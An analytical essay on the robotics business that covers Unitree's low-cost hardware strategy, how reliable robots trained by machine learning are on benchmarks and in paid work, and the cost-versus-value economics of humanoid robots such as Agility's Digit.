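Wang Xingxing, who studied mechatronics, founded Unitree in Hangzhou in 2016. At the time, most Chinese companies making legged robots copied Boston Dynamics and used hydraulics, in which high-pressure fluid moves the joints. Wang chose electric motors because he thought hydraulic parts would never be cheap or easy to make in quantity. Boston Dynamics replaced its hydraulic Atlas with an electric one in 2024.

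Cheng (2026), in *How Unitree became China's most closely watched robotics IPO*, explains how Wang kept the cost down. Other startups combined fast, weak motors with harmonic gearboxes, which multiply the turning force many times. These gearboxes could cost several thousand yuan each and contained a ring as thin as an eggshell that might break if the robot fell. Wang used slower, stronger motors that needed much less gearing, so he could fit a tough planetary gearbox costing less than 100 yuan. Suppliers of suitable motors ignored him because he wanted only enough for a few dozen robots a year, so he bought copper wire and steel sheets and wound his own.

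A four-legged robot has 12 of these motors, which would have cost 36,000 to 60,000 yuan in total at outside suppliers' prices of 3,000 to 5,000 yuan each. In 2021 Unitree sold the cheapest version of its Go1, a complete robot, for 16,000 yuan. The suppliers' motors may have been more powerful than the Go1's, but the large price gap suggests that Unitree could not have sold such a robot for 16,000 yuan if it had bought its motors. The software-first plan of buying the machine and adding the intelligence would have failed here because the parts cost too much.

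Wang's choice of customer was at least as important. He sold to universities and research institutes, which wanted a robot to program. They did their own integration for free, needed little support and were not very sensitive to price. Unitree found it could raise its price from $20,000–$30,000 to $45,000. It considered inspecting power grids but quickly pulled back, because each contract would have kept several engineers on site for a long time and brought in only a few hundred thousand yuan.

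None of this impressed investors much in 2019. Unitree had a few hundred thousand yuan left in the bank, while Deep Robotics, another Hangzhou company, founded by a professor at a prestigious university, was worth more than twice as much as Unitree. Tian Jiangchuan of Monad Ventures, who turned Wang down, now blames his "elitist arrogance" about Wang's less distinguished university. If investors give more money to founders with impressive degrees, those founders' companies will last longer whether or not they are better run. Comparing founders' backgrounds without allowing for funding could therefore make investors' preferences look like differences in founders' ability.

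Cheng writes that Unitree became profitable in 2020. It lost money again in 2022 and 2023. Sales then rose from 159 million yuan in 2023 to 393 million in 2024 and 1.7 billion in 2025, when it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) takes these sales figures from the company's prospectus and puts 2025 profit at 278 million yuan as reported, or 591 million excluding one-off items.

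Unitree's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were 70% higher than a year earlier, but its net profit fell 17% to 113 million yuan, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026). Research spending more than tripled to 127 million yuan, mainly because of AI models, the computing power to train them, more researchers and new products. Over the first nine months, profit excluding one-off items fell 19%.

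Unitree went public in August at 150.80 yuan a share, and on 29 October its shares traded at 666 yuan. With about 404 million shares, the company was worth around 270 billion yuan, or $40 billion. Figure had a similar valuation in 2025, when it had shipped about 150 robots. On 26 October, Unitree's share price was 465 times its earnings per share, compared with an average of 38.5 for Chinese makers of general machinery. Unitree is profitable, but most of its share price depends on what investors expect it to do in the future.

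Unitree's success is good evidence that a hardware-first company can make money from legged robots. It does little to show that those robots can do general work, since Caixin's *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降* (2026) reports that they still go mainly to shows and research and are not yet widely used in production work.

### A software company worth buying

Covariant is the clearest example of a software-first company in the table. Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor, founded it in 2017 with three younger AI researchers. They trained models to pick varied goods out of bins and ran the models on other companies' robot arms. In August 2024 Amazon hired Abbeel, two of his co-founders and about a quarter of the staff. It also took a non-exclusive licence to Covariant's models, so Covariant could keep selling to others.

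Amazon evidently thought Covariant's software and people were worth having. But the deal gives some reason to doubt that Covariant had a good business, since founders don't usually leave a company that is about to make a lot of money. Amazon didn't announce a price. Kiva's sale is more impressive because Amazon bought the entire company and kept using its machines.

Covariant is still a problem for the simplest version of the founder hypothesis. Its founders had almost no background in building machines, but they chose one warehouse task, bought standard robot arms and got far enough that Amazon licensed their technology.

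### Pairs of companies

Without a proper dataset, the next best thing is to compare companies that resemble each other in some important respect.

Brooks co-founded both iRobot, which made money for years before its bankruptcy, and Rethink, which ran out of cash. His training was the same both times, so something else must explain the difference. The obvious candidate is the job each robot was sold to do, since every Roomba owner had a floor to clean, but few of Rethink's customers wanted to keep retraining a robot.

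Universal Robots and Rethink competed in the same market at the same time, and Universal's technical head, Esben Østergaard, had also studied computer science. The companies differed in strategy rather than in market or training. Rethink relied on software to make up for cheap motors, and Universal didn't.

K-Scale and Unitree also fit that pattern. K-Scale's chief operating officer thought his colleagues expected AI to make up for crude hardware, while Unitree spent years making its hardware good and cheap. This comparison is weaker because Unitree had an eight-year head start.

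The two pairs slightly support a narrower claim, that companies get into trouble when they rely on software to make up for a machine that isn't good enough. The support is weak because, even if the pairs had been picked at random and each was equally likely to favour either side, both would favour this claim a quarter of the time by chance. Vicarious and Intuitive complicate the claim further, since both were hardware-first and Vicarious, which had the more ambitious arms, failed.

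The narrower claim is also limited to the models available at the time. A company that tried the same thing with better models might succeed, so the failures are better evidence that these companies relied on software too early than that relying on it is a mistake.

### Why the pattern looks stronger than it is

Famous failures are easy to remember. Jibo and Willow Garage had celebrated founders, attractive robots and a lot of press, and people were still writing about them years after they closed. Few people outside the industry have heard of Smorobot. If founders from software and AI get more attention, any list of failures compiled from memory will over-represent theirs.

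Most startups fail, so the failure rate of software-first robotics companies is meaningful only when compared with the rate for other companies. *Survival of the funded* repeats another source's figure of 90% for new businesses in general, which depends heavily on how one defines failure. If that figure were right for robotics, a list of ten software-first companies would contain nine failures on average, even if the founders' background made no difference.

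AI researchers have also been starting more robot companies since language models became popular, and young companies close more often than established ones. That alone would cause a rise in closures among AI-led companies.

The label "software-first" causes the most trouble because people often apply it after they know whether a company succeeded. Rethink designed its own joints and might have been called a hardware company if Baxter had sold. Sarcos was a hardware company for 40 years and adopted software only after its machines had disappointed, much as some American robot makers did in the 1980s. Anyone who classified it by its current business would record a hardware failure as a software company in difficulty. A fair study would have to classify each company by what it told investors at the start, using people who don't know what happened to it later.

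Boston Dynamics could soon be another example. Several of its senior managers left in early 2026, including the chief technology officer, who went to Google DeepMind (Jones, 2026, *C-suite exodus at Boston Dynamics*). In October Rohit Prasad, who had led the AI work behind Amazon's Alexa, became chief executive. His background is mainly in AI, not robotics (Pearl, 2026, *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout*). If the company is still losing money in 2030, commentators could easily blame his inexperience with machines, but that explanation would ignore the $1.3 billion it lost before he arrived.

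## How reliable robots trained by machine learning are

Rethink and K-Scale both relied on software before it was good enough to make up for their machines' weaknesses. Machine learning models have improved a great deal since then. Whether a company can rely on them now depends on how often a trained robot fails and how much help it needs when it does.

### Why 99% can be too low

If a robot completes each step of a job with probability p, failures are independent, and any one failure ruins the job, the robot finishes an n-step job with probability pⁿ. A robot that completes each step 99% of the time finishes about 82% of 20-step jobs, while one that completes each step 99.9% of the time finishes about 98%.

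A similar calculation gives the time people must spend helping a robot. If the robot attempts r tasks an hour, succeeds at each with probability p, and needs m minutes of somebody's time after each failure, it needs r(1 − p)m minutes of help an hour on average. The table assumes 60 tasks an hour and five minutes for each intervention.

| Success rate | Chance of completing 20 steps | Help needed per hour |
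|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 15 minutes |
| 99% | 82% | 3 minutes |
| 99.9% | 98% | 18 seconds |

A robot that succeeds 95% of the time needs five times as much help as one that succeeds 99% of the time. By the same arithmetic, when extra laundry data halved how often people had to intervene with Weave's robots, it also halved the time they spent helping them.

A robot that notices its mistakes can have a much higher success rate than pⁿ. If it spots every failed step and gets one more try, a step that works 99% of the time on the first try works 99.99% of the time overall, and the robot finishes the 20-step job 99.8% of the time. If it can retry only half of its failures, it finishes about 90% of jobs. Some failures, such as dropping a glass, allow no second try.

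High reliability takes a lot of testing to establish. To be 95% confident that a robot succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, an engineer would have to watch it succeed about 3,000 times in a row. Many laboratory tests consist of ten or twenty attempts, which is enough to distinguish a bad robot from a promising one but not a 95% success rate from a 99.9% one.

### Holson's chores

In September 2025, Holson set roboticists 15 chores in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. The chores fell into five groups: doors, laundry, tools, fingertip skills and wet jobs. Each group had a bronze, a silver and a gold task. To win a medal, a robot had to do the chore by itself in an uncut video at normal speed, taking no more than ten times as long as Holson did. He picked chores that seemed to need the touch, wrist strength and precision that trained robots lacked.

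Physical Intelligence responded to the Robot Olympics challenge in December 2025. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the company's robots went through a self-closing door, folded an inside-out T-shirt, turned a sock inside out, used a key, made a peanut butter sandwich and cleaned a window. They also picked up mock dog mess with a bag, washed a greasy pan, wiped a counter and cleaned peanut butter off their own grippers. One peeled an orange but broke the rules by using a metal tool. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* puts the total at 11 chores, including the orange.

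The company collected less than nine hours of data for most of the chores. It collected about eight hours for the sock chore. According to BestHub's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics*, that was 176 demonstrations, an average of a little under three minutes each.

The robots succeeded 52% of the time on average and completed 72% of the work. Physical Intelligence says it didn't do everything it could to raise the success rate. Rivière and Denain (2026) estimate in *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research organisation Epoch AI, that robots took about 2.5 times as long as a person to make the sandwich, five times as long to use the key and 20 times as long to fold the inside-out T-shirt. A medal in Holson's contest requires only one success, so it is good evidence that a robot can do a chore at all but poor evidence that anyone could depend on the robot.

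For comparison, the company also trained an ordinary vision-language model on the same chores, without the general robot training its own model had received. That version never finished a chore, and on average it completed 9% of the work. So the robots' skill came largely from earlier practice at other tasks, as the software side would predict.

Holson had expected several of the chores to need a sense of force, but when he visited the company, he learned that its robots had no force sensors. They have cameras on their wrists, close to the fingers, and he told Scientific American that these let a robot judge force by watching things bend. When it spreads peanut butter, for example, it can see the knife flex and the bread squash. This weakens Brooks's argument that robots need touch data to handle objects well, although a robot that fails half the time may still turn out to need that data.

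The robot could not hang a dress shirt because its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve, a problem that no amount of training could have fixed.

In January 2026 Holson published a harder list in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* because robots had completed nearly all of the first one more than a year sooner than he expected. The new chores include frying an egg and sliding it onto a plate, hammering in a nail, sorting a hand of cards, and getting into a car and fastening the seat belt. Another is putting on a duvet cover within 46 minutes. Four challenges from the first list remained open, including the dress shirt and the orange without a tool.

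Robots have since done parts of these tasks. BestHub reports that a robot from the Chinese company Star Motion Era peeled an orange without a tool in 1 minute 47 seconds, about a minute faster than Physical Intelligence's robot, which used one. One reported time doesn't show how often the robot succeeds. In April, a robot running Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model changed the bag in a rubbish bin. Holson's version of that chore also requires going through a door, down some steps and out to the kerb.

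### Trained robots in the laboratory

Physical Intelligence reports that its π0.7 model often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, but 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot. In a shirt-folding test on heavy industrial arms, the model nearly matched the human operators' 80.6% success rate but still failed one time in five.

The 60% to 80% figure comes from the company's own tests on new tasks. The company acknowledges that its dataset is too large for anyone to easily tell whether it includes a related skill. If some of the tasks weren't really new, the figure is too high.

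The same experiments suggest one way to make robots more reliable. Engineers usually discard clumsy demonstrations because a model that copies them becomes clumsy too. Physical Intelligence kept them, along with failures, and labelled each recording for speed, quality and mistakes. The trained robot is then told to perform at the highest quality without mistakes. In a laundry test, models trained with these labels kept improving as the company added lower-quality data, while models trained without them could get worse. Labelling therefore makes the data from robots in service more valuable, since that data includes plenty of failures.

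Independent evidence also suggests that general training helps. Rivière and Denain describe a Toyota Research Institute comparison in which a generally trained model, once fine-tuned, matched or beat single-task models on nearly every task. The comparison included about 1,800 trials on physical robots and 47,000 in simulation.

A robot can learn a task quickly and still do it unreliably. Generalist and Skild AI have announced models that learn a task from one demonstration, but a robot that learned a job in a minute and then succeeded 90% of the time would still need a person nearby. Galbot's pharmacy robot takes 40 seconds to pick a box, so it picks 90 an hour. If each failure took a person five minutes to fix, the robot would need four and a half minutes of help an hour at 99% reliability and more than 22 minutes at 95%.

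Rivière and Denain warn against assuming that a robot can repeat its performance with new objects or in a new place unless somebody has shown it doing so. Holson's example is a robot that has learned to turn a sock but may fail with a different sock, table or lighting. He thinks each step towards handling such changes takes about ten times as much data.

### Where the 12% figure comes from

Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), a summary from Stanford University's AI institute, states that robots "succeed in only 12% of real household tasks". The full report, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), shows that this figure comes from the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in which software controls a simulated robot in simulated homes. The tasks are real only in that researchers chose them by asking people what they wanted robots to do.

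The best team in 2025 fully completed 12.4% of its attempts. It scored about 26% on a second measure, which gives partial credit for each goal met. The tasks took human operators more than six minutes on average, and on the first measure a robot that misses a single goal fails the whole task. If a typical task had 20 steps, a robot that got each step right 90% of the time would complete about 12% of its attempts. The low score is therefore compatible with the much higher success rates that companies report for short tasks.

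The figure is also out of date. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second-placed team in the 2026 contest fully completed 41.2% of its attempts. If we again assume 20 steps per task, the success rate per step rose from about 90% to 96%. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the organisers had doubled the number of tasks to 100 and cut the time limit from twice the average human time to one and a half times.

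Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues won in 2025 and entered again, so their paper, *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), offers a closer comparison. On the 50 tasks common to both years, their partial-credit score rose from 0.260 to 0.371, with most of the gain coming after longer training. Their full entry, which also relied on a language model for some tasks, came ninth.

All these teams had 200 demonstrations of each task in the contest, so the scores are little evidence of how well their systems would do unfamiliar chores. Another team's system, described in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), succeeded in only 45.4% of its 1,000 attempts, but it succeeded at least once on 88 of the 100 tasks, so a video of its successes could show it doing 88 different household jobs.

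### A language model at the controls

Larchenko and colleagues tested OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra on 14 of the tasks on which their own trained model did worst. GPT-6 Astra, which controlled the simulated robot by writing code, averaged 0.639 on the partial-credit measure, against 0.108 for their model. They chose tasks on which GPT-6 Astra had already done better in trials, so the gap exaggerates its overall advantage. Still, the general-purpose model outscored one trained on thousands of demonstrations of these tasks.

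*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested the same model in simulation and then on eight physical robots. The model received written information about each robot, and sometimes hints about the task, but no demonstrations. It picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 attempts and folded cloth in 2 of 4. Mobile robots it controlled found their targets in 9 of 23 attempts. All 11 attempts to insert a plug, on three robots, failed.

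With only 18 attempts, the 17 successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 73% to 99.9%.

In simulation, GPT-6 Astra often recovered from its mistakes by trying again. Its success rate on one set of tasks roughly tripled when it was allowed ten times the usual number of steps. Retrying was much harder on physical robots, where hard contact triggered protective stops, finger motors stalled, and an overheating torso ended both attempts at collecting flowers. The model was also bad at checking its work. In one simulated test, it treated a mug as hanging on a peg because the two overlapped in the camera image, and the mug ended up on the table.

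A simulator also pauses while the model computes its next move. On a physical Unitree G1, that computation took about 90% of each run, and one handling attempt lasted more than an hour. A factory couldn't use a robot this slow, but the model might be useful for supervising a faster model. In simulation, it did best when it reviewed movements proposed by a vision-language-action model. The two together succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 7% for the faster model alone, although the researchers had also given GPT-6 Astra demonstrations beforehand.

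### Robots at paid work

The most reliable robots that handle objects for paying customers do simple jobs in places arranged around them. Amazon's Vulcan picks and stows varied goods at close to human speed in an area without people, and signals for help with the few items it can't handle. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes from containers after an employee moves it into position. Rivière and Denain estimate that robots in such warehouses are more than 99% reliable, and possibly as much as 99.9%. They rely on interviews with roboticists because companies rarely publish failure counts. They note that purpose-built systems already work well for these jobs, so the figures are weak evidence for general-purpose models.

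Dyna Robotics ran its model for 24 hours without intervention, folding more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate. Its robots then folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. About 2,000 towels failed, but a person can refold one in seconds. The work is repetitive and the items are nearly identical, so it is much less varied than household laundry. In tests, Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded 95% of the time with T-shirts and shorts, and 75% of the time with harder items such as jeans.

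CATL, a Chinese battery maker, says its humanoids succeed 99% of the time at plugging connectors into battery packs, and work as fast as people do. The connectors have flexible cables, which are hard for robots to handle. If the claim is accurate, a robot prepared for one kind of plug is now good enough for a production line. GPT-6 Astra, which had to work out how to handle each plug for itself, failed every time.

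Published totals can omit the most important number, the failure rate. Figure's humanoid spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, according to Stanford HAI. That is 72 parts an hour, so the table's assumption of 60 tasks an hour is realistic. The robot would have failed about 900 times at 99% reliability and about 4,500 times at 95%, and the published totals are consistent with either rate. Figure has been more open about a laboratory test of package sorting, releasing an uncut hour of video. It claimed 95% accuracy, and the robot worked at about a quarter of an average worker's speed.

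There is less evidence from homes and offices. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for six months, but that people had to steer them through many unusual situations. 1X is offering its Neo robot to households for about $20,000. Rivière and Denain thought a demonstration of Neo watering plants didn't look autonomous. Even a successful home trial couldn't be compared with Dyna's results with towels unless it counted remote interventions.

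### Brooks's ten-year rule

Brooks's rule is that after a laboratory demonstration of a task, a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement before it is cheap and works 99.9% of the time. Each additional nine takes another ten years, so 99.99% takes at least 20 years. By this rule, the failure rate halves about every three years after the first decade.

He bases the rule on nearly five decades of building robots and gives no data for it. His experience matters because few people have sold as many robots, but most of it is with machines that engineers programmed by hand. Holson offers Waymo as a supporting case. Its cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

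The rule is hard to test because it doesn't specify which demonstration to count from. Google's researchers had spent two or three years on grasping by 2020, which would put the starting point for picking objects at about 2017. Rivière and Denain's interviewees put the reliability of warehouse picking between 99% and 99.9% in early 2026, about nine years later. That fits Brooks's rule fairly well. Counting from an earlier grasping robot would make progress look slower still.

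Progress has been faster in folding laundry with a general robot model. Physical Intelligence demonstrated it in 2024, and by February 2026 Dyna had reached 99% on paying customers' towels. Brooks's rule is about 99.9%, so this doesn't contradict it, and getting from 99% to 99.9% may take much longer than getting to 99% did. If trained robots reach 99.9% on customers' towels well before 2034, he will have been wrong about at least one task.

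The BEHAVIOR scores can't show how soon robots will become reliable. The share of failed tasks fell from 87.6% to 58.8% between the two contests. If it kept falling by a third each year, software would succeed at 99.9% of tasks in about 16 years. If each task has 20 steps and failures per step keep falling at their recent rate, it would take about eight years. Neither number is a serious forecast, because the contest's rules changed between the two results and because a robot that improves quickly from 12% to 41% can still get stuck at 95%.

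A better objection is that Brooks measures progress in years. He says engineers need the time to find rare failures and guard against them, but how soon a rare failure appears depends on how many tasks the robots attempt. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks will appear about once a week on a single robot that does 60 tasks an hour around the clock. A hundred robots would produce it every hour or two. If the company can then train the fault away and send the new model to every robot, ten years looks too long. Faults from wear, however, depend on how much each robot has been used. Agility's loose cable appeared only after thousands of steps, and some parts will take years to wear out no matter how many robots a company has.

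Brooks also gives some reasons to expect faster progress. In his September 2025 talk *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, Brooks (2025) called this a golden age for putting robots to work, because phones and electric scooters had made cameras, motors and batteries cheap and plentiful. His rule covers low cost as well as reliability, and other industries have already lowered some of the costs.

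Holson has also shortened his forecast for home robots, from at least 15 years away to at least six. He sees reliability and safety as the main obstacles.

It also isn't clear that every robot needs to be 99.9% reliable. Rivière and Denain think a robot that folded laundry and cleaned with better than 90% reliability could find a large market at around $20,000. A home robot that did 20 chores a day would fail about twice a day at 90% reliability and once every 50 days at 99.9%. Brooks thinks customers lose patience unless they can assume a robot will work, and two failures a day would surely test their patience. But people may tolerate a badly folded shirt far more readily than a dropped pan of hot oil, so a robot could be reliable enough to sell for laundry years before it is safe enough to cook.

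## Whether a general-purpose robot earns more than it costs

Even a very reliable robot loses money if people can do the same work for less. One robot's yearly cost is roughly

C = (P + I)/L + R + E + S + F,

where P is the purchase price, I is the cost of integration, L is the robot's working life in years, and the other terms are the yearly costs of repairs (R), energy (E), supervision (S) and financing (F). The labour it replaces is worth

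V = w × h × s,

where w is what an hour of a worker's time costs the employer, h is the number of hours of useful work the robot does in a year, and s is how much it gets done in an hour compared with a person. The robot pays for itself if V is larger than C.

### Holson's example

In *Humanoid Robots*, an essay he wrote while at Robust.AI, Benjie Holson estimated the yearly cost of a humanoid robot. He assumed it would cost $60,000 and last three years, or $20,000 a year. Repairs and the income lost during them add $4,000 a year. Remote and on-site supervision adds another $2,000, on the optimistic assumption that one remote operator can look after 50 robots. The total is $26,000 a year.

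A warehouse worker costs an employer about $30 an hour, including taxes, healthcare and supervision. At six eight-hour shifts a week, that comes to about $75,000 a year, nearly three times the cost of the robot.

Holson then makes two deductions. The first is 15%, because a robot stands idle when its task runs out, whereas a person finds something else to do. He had seen in 2011 how much of a job consists of side tasks, when his employer, Anybots, considered offering remotely operated security robots. A guard told the company that his work included checking that doors were locked, turning off lights and unplugging the coffee machine.

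The second deduction is for speed. At Everyday Robots, Holson's team worked hard to cut the time a robot took to wipe a table to about 45 seconds. He then timed a person, who did a better job in 4.5 seconds. He assumes his hypothetical robot works at a third of human speed, which leaves $21,000 worth of work a year, $5,000 less than the robot costs.

The first row of the table gives Holson's result, and the other rows change his assumptions.

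| Assumption | Yearly cost | Value of work | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holson's example | $26,000 | $21,000 | −$5,000 |
| The robot is never idle | $26,000 | $25,000 | −$1,000 |
| The robot costs $30,000 | $16,000 | $21,000 | +$5,000 |
| The robot costs $120,000 | $46,000 | $21,000 | −$25,000 |
| It works at half human speed | $26,000 | $32,000 | +$6,000 |
| Two shifts a day, same working life | $32,000 | $42,000 | +$10,000 |
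| Two shifts a day, half the working life | $52,000 | $42,000 | −$10,000 |

Halving the robot's price helps about as much as raising its speed from a third to half of a person's. But Holson thinks a price of $30,000 is nearly impossible and that a company aiming for $60,000 could easily end up at $120,000. Even a free robot would save only $20,000 a year, while matching human speed would add about $42,000.

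Running the robot for a second shift helps only if it will be replaced after a set time regardless of use, for example after three years because a better model is available. If it wears out after a fixed number of working hours, a second shift doubles the daily loss.

Some of these assumptions are out of date. Holson thought that getting robots to work faster than the people who teach them by teleoperation was an open research problem, but Generalist has since reported doing it. But he also left out the costs of energy, financing and integration. Energy is cheap, since a robot averaging 500 watts for 2,500 hours a year would use less than $200 of electricity at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour. Integration could easily cost more than everything else.

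### The rest of the installation bill

Understanding AI doesn't cite a study for its claim that the robot has historically been "well under half" the cost of a deployment. One likely basis is *The State of Industrial Robotics*, in which one robot maker among the nine organisations interviewed put integration at four to five times the robot's price. That would make the robot 17% to 20% of the total cost. Julie Shah of MIT, a co-author, later gave MIT Sloan the same ratio as a general rule, so the two sources aren't independent.

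Boston Consulting Group has a different rule of thumb, advising customers to budget at least three times the robot's price for the whole project, according to Robotics Business Review's *Beyond ROI*. A $65,000 arm would therefore need a budget of at least $195,000. If the job also needs conveyors or other machinery, the total may be four or five times the robot's price.

In both estimates, the robot is less than half the cost, but neither is based on a sample of actual bills, and both are for conventional factory arms. Agility expects to spend only about $15,000 delivering and installing a Digit humanoid, which contains $150,000 of parts. If that is accurate, humanoids avoid most of the usual integration cost. But the figure covers only Agility's spending, and the customer's engineers may also have a lot of work to do.

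The best economic argument for a general-purpose robot is that its second job should need less integration than its first. Suppose a company spends $100,000 integrating an arm for a product it makes for two years. That averages $50,000 a year, and the company has to pay for integration again for the next product. If preparing the robot for a second two-year job costs only $10,000, the average over the four years falls to $27,500 a year.

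### Agility's thousand robots

Agility's listing documents contain the most detailed public figures for a humanoid. A $300 million order for 1,000 of its robots runs for three years, so each robot brings in about $100,000 a year, close to the planned rent of $8,500 a month.

Each Digit v4 contains $125,000 of materials and brings in $100,000 a year in rent. Over three years that is $300,000, which leaves $175,000 after materials. Black (2026), in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*, calls the $100,000 and the $125,000 a mismatch, but this compares the materials with only one year's rent.

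The order is for Digit v5, whose parts will cost more at first. TMTPost's *人形机器人的第一份公账* (2026), a Chinese analysis of Agility's finances, puts their cost at about $150,000 and attributes the increase to extra sensors and safety computing. Sankar gives Agility's estimates for installation and service, and calculates loan payments assuming Agility borrows 80% of the cost of parts at 12% interest. The table applies these figures to both models over the three-year contract.

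| Per robot over three years | With v4 materials | With v5 materials |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Materials | $125,000 | $150,000 |
| **Left after materials** | **$175,000** | **$150,000** |
| Delivery and installation | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Software and maintenance | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| Interest | $19,600 | $23,500 |
| **Left for everything else** | **$95,400** | **$66,500** |

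"Everything else" includes assembly labour, the factory, research, sales and administration. Each robot could therefore make a profit before those costs, if it works as planned and the customer pays for the full three years. The company as a whole would still be far from profitable. In its finance chief's model, research costs $115 million in 2026, and sales and administration cost $60 million. A thousand robots that each leave $66,500 would cover less than five months of that spending.

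Agility assumes that a robot will bring in $535,000 over five years of service, including a $25,000 installation fee. Parts, installation and service would take $240,000 of that, leaving an average of $59,000 a year. At that rate, Agility would need about 3,000 rented robots to cover spending at its 2026 level, not counting interest and assembly labour. Its illustrative schedule has 800 Digit v5 robots at work in 2027 and 7,000 in 2030.

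The five-year life is one of the less certain assumptions. Agility reduced the value of its equipment, which is mostly deployed robots, by $2.8 million in 2025. Sankar suspects the company was retiring earlier models before they were five years old. If a v5 lasted only three years, its parts, installation and service would cost $70,000 a year instead of $48,000. The rent would still cover that, but it would leave much less for the company's other expenses.

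The order comes from one customer, which the filing describes as a related party, meaning it has some other connection to Agility, such as owning shares. The order is also conditional. According to TMTPost, each new use the robots master releases another batch, and the two companies have to agree how much work the robots must do in each use. These terms protect Agility from having to deliver a thousand robots that can't do the job, but they make the $300 million closer to a maximum than a forecast.

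For each robot deployed, the customer also receives 453 warrants, which are rights to buy Agility shares at a set price. Agility has to subtract their value from its revenue. A warrant can't be worth more than the share it buys, so at the first day's closing price of $11.51, the warrants were worth at most about $5,200 per robot. They are a minor cost unless the share price rises a lot.

Nearly two thirds of Agility's sales in 2025 came from related parties, including an investor that bought five robots for about $210,000 each. Agility had equipment on its books worth $15.9 million, mostly robots at customers' sites, but the category that includes its rental income brought in only $213,349. Even if all of that had been rent, it would have paid for only about 25 months' use of one robot at the v5 rate.

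To fill this order for a thousand robots, Agility also has to buy about $150 million of parts. It had $103 million in cash at the end of 2025 and had spent almost as much that year. Management and the auditor warned of substantial doubt that it could stay in business without the merger money. Rojas reports that Agility raised about $465 million in all, including $201 million from a group led by the electronics manufacturer Foxconn and $100 million in a separate funding round. Unless Agility can borrow, the parts would take about a third of the $465 million.

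### What the customer gets

A customer who rents a Digit pays $102,000 a year, or about $49 an hour if the robot works one shift, five days a week. Sankar estimates that a warehouse worker costs $24 to $28 an hour, so the robot matches that only if it works about 330 hours a month, or two shifts a day.

That comparison assumes the robot does as much in an hour as a person. Agility says Digit can work at most 20 hours a day. If the robot worked that long every day and labour cost $26 an hour, it would have to do at least 54% as much per hour as a person to break even. Agility uses a higher labour cost of about $30.50 an hour, which lowers the requirement to 46%.

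Customers who buy the robot instead pay about $200,000, according to Crowe, plus $20,000 for installation and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. This comes to $400,000 over five years, $135,000 less than renting. But the buyer bears the loss if the robot wears out early or a better one appears.

The best evidence of Digit's output comes from GXO's warehouse in Georgia, where Digit took about 17 months to move 100,000 totes. TMTPost calculates that this is 196 a day for the whole site, about what one worker might do in a single shift. If all three of Agility's robots with GXO were at the site the whole time, each moved an average of about 65 totes a day. At the v5 rent, each tote would cost about $4.30 to move, compared with 43 cents for a worker who earns $26 an hour and moves one a minute.

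This doesn't mean that Digit takes ten times as long as a person to lift a tote, because the robots may have spent most of the day waiting for totes or may not have worked every day. As Nexithon Technologies points out, nobody publishes the number of totes per robot per hour or the number of hours each robot works. TMTPost estimates the hours per robot from Agility's total of 65,000 hours across nine sites. If each site had three to five robots for one to two years, each robot worked between 720 and 2,400 hours a year. This estimate is very rough because the number of robots and their time at each site are guesses.

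General-purpose software would be more valuable than Holson's example suggests if a robot had long periods without work. He deducted only 15% for idle time because he assumed that the main task would nearly fill a shift. If a robot is idle for most of the day, unloading pallets or tending a machine between tote deliveries could double or triple the value of its work. Agility lists both jobs among those planned for Digit v5.

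GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, says the company hasn't yet made a return on humanoids and is a couple of years away from one. But GXO has agreed to put Digit robots in two more warehouses in early 2027, and has signed a letter of intent with Apptronik that could bring in up to 1,000 robots over four years. TMTPost says GXO is paying to gain experience before the robots improve. That seems plausible, and having several suppliers gives GXO a better chance of a low price later. If GXO is paying for experience, its repeat orders are weaker evidence than usual that the robots save money.

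### Rest breaks

A robot's duty cycle is the share of time it can work, given that it has to stop to recharge or cool down. If it works for t minutes and then stops for r minutes, the duty cycle is t/(t + r).

Digit v5 runs for only 90 minutes on a charge, while v4 could run for about four hours. But v5 recharges in nine minutes, so it can work 91% of the time, compared with about 67% for v4. That is nearly 22 hours a day, more than most warehouses have work for.

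Heat is a bigger problem for cheaper robots. According to Knuhtsen of SemiAnalysis, a year or two before mid-2026 Unitree's G1 could carry a box of a couple of kilograms for at most five minutes before it had to cool down for 30 to 60, a duty cycle of 8% to 14%. The current figures are five to 15 minutes of work for every ten of rest, a duty cycle of 33% to 60%.

In Holson's example, this would reduce the $21,000 of work a year to between $7,000 and $13,000. After $6,000 for repairs and supervision, the owner could afford to pay about $3,000 for the robot at the lower figure and $20,000 at the higher one. A difference of ten minutes in how long the motors can run before they overheat therefore changes the affordable price about sixfold. (Two robots could take turns to keep the job going, but the owner would have to buy both.)

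### Who is buying humanoids

Most buyers so far are in China. Chinese companies shipped more than 97% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Black. Helen Fang of HSBC visited suppliers in Beijing and estimated that China would ship about three times as many in 2026 as in 2025. She attributes about half of Chinese demand to factories, 30% to government and private programmes, and 20% to exhibitions and demonstrations.

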